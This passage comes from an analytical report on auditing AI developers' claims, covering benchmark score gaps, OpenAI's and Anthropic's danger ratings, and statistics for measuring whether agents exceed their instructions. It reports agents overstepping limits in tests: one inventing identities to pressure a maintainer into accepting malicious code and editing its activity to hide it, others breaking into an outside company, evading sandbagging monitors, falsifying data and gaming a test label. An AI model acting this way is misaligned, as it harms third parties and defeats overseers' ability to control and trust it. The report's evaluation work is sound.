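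ARC Prize avoided a similar error in the other direction. At its high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 82 percent of those right. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 finished first tended to be easier, and counting the missing answers as wrong would have lowered the score to about 30 percent.

### How often anyone else reports a score

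These cases became known because they were prominent, so they can't show how common such gaps are. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports in November 2026, all for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only eight included an evaluation by a third party. In 22, the developers had copied at least some of their competitors' scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have been different. Language models classified the reports, and no human has checked the results yet. The sample also excludes models whose documentation doesn't link to a paper.

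Others may test a model after its launch even if the launch report includes no outside test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected published scores from developers, leaderboards and researchers, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2 percent had scores from only one party. That party was often not the developer. Scores that came only from the developer made up 15.1 percent on agent benchmarks and 0.8 percent on safety benchmarks.

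In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5 percent, which the researchers use as a warning level. Across all combinations with scores from more than one party, the share was only 7.2 percent, so the size of the problem depends heavily on which comparisons are counted. The warning level also does not account for chance, although two honest runs of the same model on a 100-question test can easily differ by that much.

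The published information is rarely enough to find the cause of a disagreement. Reuel and colleagues checked 180 combinations that both the developer and an outsider had reported, to see whether each had stated basic settings such as the maximum length of an answer. The outsiders had stated 16.6 percent of these settings on average, and the developers had stated none.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers and outsiders choose to test, using 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources. Outsiders covered topics such as bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers did. But only developers could report reliably on matters such as the sources of their training data, and in interviews they described these disclosures as a low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

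No published study seems to have compared developers' scores with outside scores across many models and calculated the average difference. *Evaluation Cards* comes closest, but its main findings cover how often scores diverge, not whose were higher. How much developers' benchmark scores are inflated on average is therefore unknown. The drop from 25 to 10 percent for o3 should not be treated as typical, because that case drew attention for its large gap.

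### What a rerun can detect

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications on the flaws of benchmarks, from poor documentation to deliberate gaming. For an auditor with a developer's score in hand, the main causes of a misleading number fall into five groups:

| Cause | What happens | Does a rerun of the same test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
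| Selection | The developer reports its best version, run or benchmark | Only if the outsider tests the released version or repeats the run |
| Contamination | The model has seen the questions or answers in training | No |
| Settings | The harness, prompt or tools differ | Yes, but finding the cause requires the developer's settings |
| Extra computing | The model thinks longer or makes more attempts than customers can afford | Yes, if the outsider uses ordinary limits |
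| Flawed questions | The test marks right answers as wrong, or the reverse | No |

Contamination survives a rerun because the model still remembers the answers when somebody else asks the questions. Epoch AI's rerun of o3 could not have settled whether OpenAI had trained on FrontierMath, since OpenAI had access to most of the problems in both runs. Held-out problems are a better check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on those held out from it:

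| Part of the test | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 25% | 55% |

If GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised solutions, it should have done better on the problems that OpenAI could see. It did better on those problems in the easier tiers but worse in the hardest one, and Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Branford and Kraft argue that the deal between OpenAI and Epoch AI undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. Their complaint about secrecy is fair, but these results give no clear sign that access to the solutions raised the model's score. The results can't rule out a modest effect either, because the held-out part of Tiers 1–3 has only 53 problems. By a rough calculation, the true advantage on the visible problems in those tiers could be anywhere from −5 to 25 percentage points.

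Held-out questions also fail to detect when developers train a model on exercises that closely resemble a benchmark without using any of its questions. Branford and Kraft suspect some developers do this for SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in software. The model will still score high on new questions of the same kind, but its score will be a less reliable guide to how well it does other programming work.

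Flawed questions affect the developer's score and the outsider's score equally, so the two may match and both be wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Some errors had lowered models' scores. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI found a fault in its marking program and raised the scores of five OpenAI models and settings that had solved the affected problem correctly. Finding such errors requires checking the questions and answers, as Epoch AI did.

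Selection is the hardest cause to check from outside. Small choices about which attempts to count can change a score, because models don't solve the same problems every time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of FrontierMath's 48 hardest private problems (13 percent) in each of two runs with different setups. The two runs did not solve all the same problems, and together they solved eight (17 percent). A developer that counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds will report a higher number than one that makes a single attempt, so readers need to know which method the developer used.

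A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked for public scores from 12 organisations that the Indian government supports. Only one, Sarvam AI, had published results across several of the eight fields they surveyed, and for nine they found no results in any of those fields. Sarvam's largest model scored 98.6 percent on MATH-500, which the leading developers no longer report because nearly all strong models do well on it, and 11.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. Sarvam published both scores, but if it had published only the first, a rerun would have confirmed that score without revealing the weakness.

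An auditor can guard against selective reporting by having the developer name its tests, settings and number of attempts before the runs begin, and then report every result. To confirm that no runs are missing, the auditor needs the developer's internal records as well as access to the model.

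## How OpenAI and Anthropic decide that a danger level has been reached

Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but a high danger rating can be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimated that new monitoring for its strongest models added roughly 20 percent to the computing power they use. An auditor would therefore look first for danger ratings that are too low, although both OpenAI and Anthropic have put models under stricter safeguards before they were sure the models needed them.

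### OpenAI's levels and who assigns them

The Preparedness Framework is about severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has High and Critical levels for cyberattack and for two other areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses tools to make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
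| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A rating starts with automated tests that have preset thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews the results. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an attack supervised by experts or a test by outsiders. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence, so no single score determines the level.

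OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. This procedure is weaker than GAO's for weapons, in which experts from outside the programme assign the level and a manager who disagrees must object in writing.

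### How the cyber rating rose

OpenAI raised its cyber rating twice in about seven months. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyberattack. OpenAI describes this as a precaution in the model's system card.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this view only the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access.

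Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It cited the suspicion about Astra and a July incident in which other OpenAI agents, while taking a cyber test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. It released the model two days later, but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cyber work.

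The evidence for the rating came partly from automated tests. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and a model gets credit for turning each flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that this may be too high, because Astra could have seen old flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore put together a new set of 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

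The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts supervised these attacks for safety and checked the results, but couldn't give Astra any ideas. Astra started with a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and common research tools. It found previously unknown flaws and gained control after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a test on an operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

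Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular's results confirm that Astra is far more capable than its predecessor, but they don't clearly confirm that it has reached the level OpenAI assigned it. OpenAI says Astra meets a condition that requires working attacks of every severity on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular tested many more targets, but Astra didn't succeed against any that were fully hardened. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and the framework's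 wording makes this kind of disagreement between raters more likely.

A company that wanted to stay at High could have used Irregular's findings to argue for it. OpenAI chose Critical anyway, which suggests that developers don't always play down danger. Its motives may have been mixed. OpenAI made the decision a few weeks after its agents had attacked another company, when a rating that looked too low would have been embarrassing. Customers can also read a Critical rating as a sign that the product is powerful.

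It is harder to judge whether OpenAI then did what the framework requires. At Critical, the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But the framework doesn't define that standard, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Instead, it worked out the safeguards while testing Astra, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and then judged its own safeguards to be sufficient. The pauses delayed OpenAI and cost it money, but outsiders have no written standard to compare them with.

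### How weak elicitation lowers a danger rating

The Astra system card shows several ways in which weak elicitation can make a danger rating too low.

One is that the model refuses to answer. OpenAI trains its models to turn down dangerous requests, so a test of dangerous knowledge may measure their manners as well as their ability. To correct for this, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success. These are Astra's results on the four tests for the High level in biology:

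| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the multiple-choice test, Astra falls below the threshold only if refusals count as failures. It answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, or 63.3 percent, and refused 16. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, which raises the score to 90 percent. That is an upper limit, because Astra would probably have got some of those 16 questions wrong. If OpenAI had left the refusals out, Astra would still have scored 38 out of 44, or 86 percent.

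Three of the four scores were above their thresholds, and OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution. It added that laboratory studies might later change this conclusion, and that two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran the virology test on an early version of Astra. Leaving out the questions the model refused to answer, Astra scored 57.8 percent, which was close to OpenAI's own figures and the highest score SecureBio had seen.

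The version of the model tested matters even more. In its normal configuration, Astra completed 2.4 percent of a set of tasks that required a working demonstration of an attack. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved security workers, it completed 92 percent. The ordinary product mostly refuses to write attacks, so an outsider who tested only that version could easily underestimate Astra's ability to write them. OpenAI's framework calls for tests on a version that almost never refuses, and the company used one for the most dangerous biology tests.

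Time limits have the same effect. Astra needed 29 hours for its first successful attack on the browser. A test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure, but an attacker can leave the model running for a week.

Testers have the most trouble with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, the model got past even monitors built to catch it. OpenAI stresses that most of its evidence about evasion comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. Still, if Astra did sandbag on its own, OpenAI might not notice, which weakens every result that puts Astra below a threshold. Under the framework, testers can either find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real score. The allowance for refusals is an upper limit of this kind, but it doesn't help with a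 model that gives wrong answers on purpose.

### "We found no sign" and "we have ruled it out"

Finding no sign of an ability is far from ruling it out, as Irregular's seven hardest challenges show. Suppose Astra could solve a share p of all challenges of this difficulty, and Irregular's seven are a random sample. The chance that it fails all seven is (1 − p)⁷, which is still 5 percent when p is 0.35. By the usual standard, seven failures are therefore compatible with a model that solves about a third of such challenges. That success rate would be very useful to an attacker with 20 targets.

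OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below Critical in biology rests on four tests in which it found no sign of that level. In one, the model predicts which altered versions of a virus shell will still assemble properly. In another, it predicts how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. Here are its best results:

| Test | Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of virus shells | 0.53 | 0.60 |
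| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four thresholds, though it came close on virus shells. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and based them partly on experts' opinions, including a survey of 14 outsiders for the three newest tests. It also says the tests are stand-ins for the abilities that matter. An expert who wanted to design a new pathogen would need other skills too, and might get useful help from a model that predicts none of these results especially well. OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical", a reasonable decision on this evidence, but one that doesn't rule the ability out.

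In August OpenAI had used a more cautious rule for cyberattack, tightening its controls because it could not rule out the Critical level. It had a reason to treat cyberattack and biology differently, since Astra's cyber results had just jumped and its biology results had barely moved. But if OpenAI applied the August rule to every area, it would need to explain what evidence would rule out the Critical level in biology.

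A lower score on a biology test doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows less about proteins than its predecessor. In one test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to work out which of five designed proteins would stick to a target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent, and Astra, a stronger model, scored zero. OpenAI replaced the test after reading the records and finding that some versions of the model had learned from a label in the test's files that exactly one protein was right.

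The self-improvement rating has a different weakness. OpenAI rated Astra below High after five tests. In one, Astra had to find bugs in OpenAI's past experiments, and it solved 32 of 41. But OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps its researchers, and none of the tests measures how much faster they work with Astra. OpenAI could come closer to measuring this by giving Astra to some teams but not others and comparing their progress.

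### Anthropic's move away from safety levels

Anthropic used to have a stricter rule about ruling out dangerous capabilities. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was built around AI Safety Levels, which were sets of safeguards named after laboratory biosafety levels. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the third level's safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. It said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give serious help to somebody making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

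This precaution came well before OpenAI's 2026 ratings. A company that only wanted low danger ratings could have waited for proof that the model had crossed the threshold, which might have taken months of laboratory work.

The third version of the policy took effect in February 2026. It relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic makes its case for how dangerous its models are, and on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for its safety work. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including that the new version drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Semafor reported in February that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

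One argument for this change is that if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. But the change also means that a danger rating at Anthropic now triggers less than it did. Under the old policy, outsiders could work out what the company had promised to do from the rating alone, but now they also need to know how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic believes it is.

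Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows how the new approach works. Much of it is about whether Anthropic's models would do harm without anyone asking them to, whereas OpenAI's cyber levels are based only on what a model can do. The report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known faults in their behaviour is low, and that a severe unknown fault affecting all their behaviour is "very unlikely".

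Four lines of evidence support the last of these claims: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of how those models behave. On their own, they lead Anthropic only to "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. If models often recognise that they are in a test, both the experience with earlier models and the tests of the current ones could be misleading in the same way. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

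The report also contains Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review can catch mistakes in the argument, but it isn't independent, because Claude belongs to the model family being assessed. METR provided an outside view and, according to thezvi, questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk is low. The next report will therefore need a better argument, even if it reaches the same conclusion.

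Anthropic still uses levels for some abilities. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model at CB-1, the lower of two levels for chemical and biological weapons, but not at CB-2, which covers novel weapons. It also finds that AI hasn't produced a sustained doubling of the speed of research.

The finding on research speed is difficult to check, even with a number that Anthropic published in the same month. The company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, and noted that its own models had supplied the ratings behind this figure. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, well short of double. But Claude also helps with work that people lead. If that work went 1.5 times as fast, the total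 time would fall to 0.74 / 1.5, or 49 percent of what it was, and research would be about twice as fast.

The answer therefore depends mostly on how much Claude speeds up the work it doesn't lead, and Anthropic's own staff are best placed to estimate this. They may overestimate the speedup, because people can feel faster with a new tool than they are, or underestimate it, because they can forget how long the work used to take.

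The September finding may be out of date. According to the Swedish news report *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

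Anthropic has also slowed down when no promise required it to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January because it had raised its safety and security standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is evidence against the idea that Anthropic dropped its promise simply to go faster. But when pausing is voluntary, outsiders won't know in advance whether a company will do it.

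### Scoring the companies' frameworks

Outsiders who can't test a model can still assess the company's rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) did this for 12 AI companies. The researchers, who worked at the risk management organisation SaferAI, took 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and weighted them. They scored every company on every criterion and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

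Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
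| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

In the last of the four parts, analysis and evaluation, a company says how much risk it will accept and which measurements show that a model has reached a limit. Even a company that adopted every good idea in the industry would score only 39 percent on this part. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

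Governance is different, because other industries worked out long ago how to stop managers from overruling safety staff. The combined score of 75 percent suggests that AI companies could copy much of this now. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a position similar to a chief risk officer, and it scored 75 percent on that criterion, against a median of zero.

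These scores are based only on the companies' written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues say that a company might not do what it has written down, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was a good one. A company could therefore raise its score just by writing a better document. A company can also do more than its framework spells out. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 were expensive precautions that its framework had described only vaguely. Anthropic's score predates the third version of its policy. The new version might do worse on one point, because the researchers expect a framework to include a commitment to pause when safeguards aren't good enough.

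Using aviation and nuclear power as the standard is also open to dispute, because those industries have had decades to learn from accidents. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural for a field as young as AI. But a company can meet some criteria without decades of experience or new science, such as stating who makes the final decision on a release and what would lead that person to block it.

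A higher score wouldn't answer Kasirzadeh's objections to the ratings themselves. She doubts that raters would agree with each other, that the levels track the real risk, and that it makes sense to rate models one at a time. OpenAI's framework, which came out after her paper, contains partial answers to all of these:

- On agreement between raters, the company uses thresholds that it sets before a test. This helps with the automated tests, but people still decide what the scores add up to, as the disagreement over "hardened" targets shows.
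- On whether the levels track the risk, OpenAI uses levels only for dangers that it thinks it can measure, and checks its automated tests with deep dives. A danger that nobody can measure yet, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, goes into a separate group for research and gets no level.
- On rating models one at a time, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The capability rating itself is still about a single model.

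Vague wording in these documents matters more as laws start to rely on them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but according to Stelling and colleagues, it is unclear what would count as breaking it. A violation is easier to prove when a developer has precise rules than when it promises to act "as appropriate", so the fine could encourage companies to promise less.

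### When the company changes the scale

A model's rating can also become more favourable if the company changes the levels, even when the model stays the same. This is a separate problem from a wrong rating, because each rating may be correct under the rules in force when it was given.

OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The company removed the lower two in April 2025, saying that they had played no part in how the framework worked. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that they triggered nothing but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous a model was. They would also have let an auditor watch a model's rating climb from Low to Medium before it reached a level with consequences. Now the ratings don't distinguish a model far below High from one just below it.

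In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, saying it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and moved nuclear and radiological threats to the research category. It also allowed itself to require weaker safeguards if a competitor released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. To do so, it must publicly announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the last two conditions.

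Anthropic has also changed its levels. Its August report lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model that was below the old threshold may be above the new one, or the reverse, so an auditor can't assume that two findings of "not reached" used the same threshold.

Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had met one of the goals in its Roadmap. The goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's protections against weapons requests at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme put together. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. The company set the goal, built the system and compared its results with the outsiders'. The comparison has some independence because Anthropic didn't produce the outsiders'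 findings, but it did decide which findings counted as more serious.

Companies have good reasons to revise their levels. A threshold from 2023 may describe a danger that turned out to be minor, or miss one that nobody had thought of. Stelling and colleagues object to revisions made without a list of changes and the reasons for them, because outsiders then can't tell whether the levels have been improved or weakened. Both companies now publish such lists. They could also rate their latest model under both the old and new wording for a while, as Naik and colleagues did when they changed the rules of AgentStripes. If Opus 5.5 were below CB-2 on both versions, the change wouldn't have affected its rating, so there would be no need to argue about it.

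OpenAI is changing its approach in ways that will make such comparisons harder. In August, it said it needed to go beyond its current framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews before a model can move from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to customers. It also introduces safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

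A safety case can cover things that a level leaves out, such as how a model behaves and how well its monitors work. But levels such as High and Critical are easier to compare than two long safety cases, especially if parts of the safety cases are secret. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so an auditor would want to know which ones the group doesn't review.

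## Rating whether an agent stays within its instructions

An agent stays within its instructions if it takes only actions that the people responsible for it have authorised. OpenAI's cyber levels don't cover this, because they rate ability. To justify a conduct level, a tester has to show how often and in which situations an agent oversteps, and that it would behave the same way when nobody is testing it. The results published in 2026 don't meet this standard, and some contradict each other.

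### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, gave agents a hacking exercise that required them to break into simulated networks and find a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts in total. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, across 10 of those attempts.

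In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

AISI had left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Customers don't get the models in this form. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

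The limits of the exercise weren't fully written down either. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. Most people would understand that permission to download tools doesn't allow an agent to deceive a stranger, but it is less obvious that the agent may not register an account with an outside service, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Unless the tester writes down the limits beforehand, two raters can count different violations in the same records.

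Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent. To allow for chance, a statistician would put an interval around this figure. The Wilson interval, which works well for small counts, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 10 out of 122 it runs from about 4.5 to 14.4 percent.

The 8.2 percent rate combines seven models whose individual rates ranged from 0 to 21 percent. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent (interval 11 to 35 percent), which is strong evidence that it can behave this way. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, or 3 percent (interval 0.5 to 15 percent). The other five models had 44 runs between them, all clean. If the runs were split equally, each model had about nine, which is compatible with overstepping 28 percent of the time. AISI's results are therefore very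 little evidence that these five models are safe.

Even if all 122 runs had been clean and had come from one model, the true rate could have been as high as 2.4 percent, since (1 − 0.024)¹²² is about 0.05. For larger numbers of clean runs, this upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. To show that an agent oversteps less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 clean runs. If one run goes wrong, the tester needs about 47,000 in total. A limit this low is reasonable for a popular product, because a company whose agents carry out 100,000 difficult tasks a day would still see about ten violations a day at that rate.

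### Runs that resemble each other

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble the work the agent will do once deployed. Running the same task 100 times reveals a lot about how the agent behaves on that task, but very little about whether it stays within its instructions on a different kind of task.

AISI's runs were all versions of one exercise. They were also not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts in public that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol's single bad run involved a credential that another company's agent had left behind. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent, so a count of 19 makes the evidence look broader than it is.

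Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If n runs fall into groups of m similar ones, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results within a group, the runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 122 runs split evenly between AISI's two simulated networks and ρ is 0.1. They would then be worth 122 / (1 + 60 × 0.1), or about 17 independent runs. If all of them had been clean, the limit would be about 16 percent instead of 2.4. The same correction affects large tests. A tester who repeats each of 300 tasks 100 times gets 30,000 runs, but with the same correlation they are worth only about 2,750, enough to support a limit of roughly 1 in 900.

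The value of 0.1 is an illustration, and a tester can estimate the real one from the results. In general, a tester with a fixed number of test runs learns more about an agent's conduct by trying new situations than by repeating old ones.

Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI's Astra system card, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. Because these figures come from one task, a buyer can't use them to determine whether Astra would falsify a company's accounts.

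### Tests that rank the same models differently

After the July incident, AISI built a simulated version of the situation. Other language models stood in for the internet, so no real system was at risk. AISI published the results for Astra on 28 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI had again switched off the filters against cyberattack.

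OpenAI's own tests put the two newer models in the opposite order:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacks a decoy outside its task when the task is nearly impossible | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: looks for a way round a warning or access restriction at work | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: retries or gets round a command that a second model has blocked | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: causes an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
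| OpenAI: receives a serious flag in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| AISI: completes a supply-chain attack in a simulated cyber exercise | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Part of the disagreement may arise because OpenAI's decoy test counts substantial attacks, while AISI's figure counts completed ones, which take skill as well as willingness. If two models both tried in 40 percent of runs, and one succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts and the other in 16 percent, they would complete attacks in about 29 and 6 percent of runs. The more capable model would look worse even though both had the same tendency to attack. But AISI also found that Astra carried out various kinds of unauthorised activity more often than its predecessors, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

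The wording of the instructions also has a large effect. In an earlier set of AISI's results, which OpenAI included in the system card, Astra took such actions in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet. When AISI told it more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, this fell to 2 of 500 (0.4 percent). Clear instructions therefore prevent most of the violations, but an agent that ignores a clear prohibition once in 250 runs is still a problem for anyone who uses it on thousands of tasks.

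OpenAI published a rate of 12 percent (60 out of 499), and AISI published 29.2 percent less than four weeks later. Chance can't explain the gap, because the 95 percent interval around the first figure is about 9.5 to 15.2 percent. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the system card came out, so the set-up or the way of counting probably changed. The interval covers only sampling error, and a change in the test can easily move a rate by more than that.

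Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-5.5 ever did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A strict rater would count every attack that followed as a violation, while a lenient one could argue that the agent had asked and nobody had refused. An agent can also ask too often, and the two-sided curves of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues allow for this kind of excess.

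OpenAI's low rates for Astra are harder to interpret because the company knew what had gone wrong with earlier models. It designed the decoy test after the Hugging Face incident. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate that incident, told readers not to be reassured when specific faults fall to nearly zero. According to Transformer, he thinks this looks like "whack-a-mole", in which a company removes particular behaviours but leaves the underlying drives in place.

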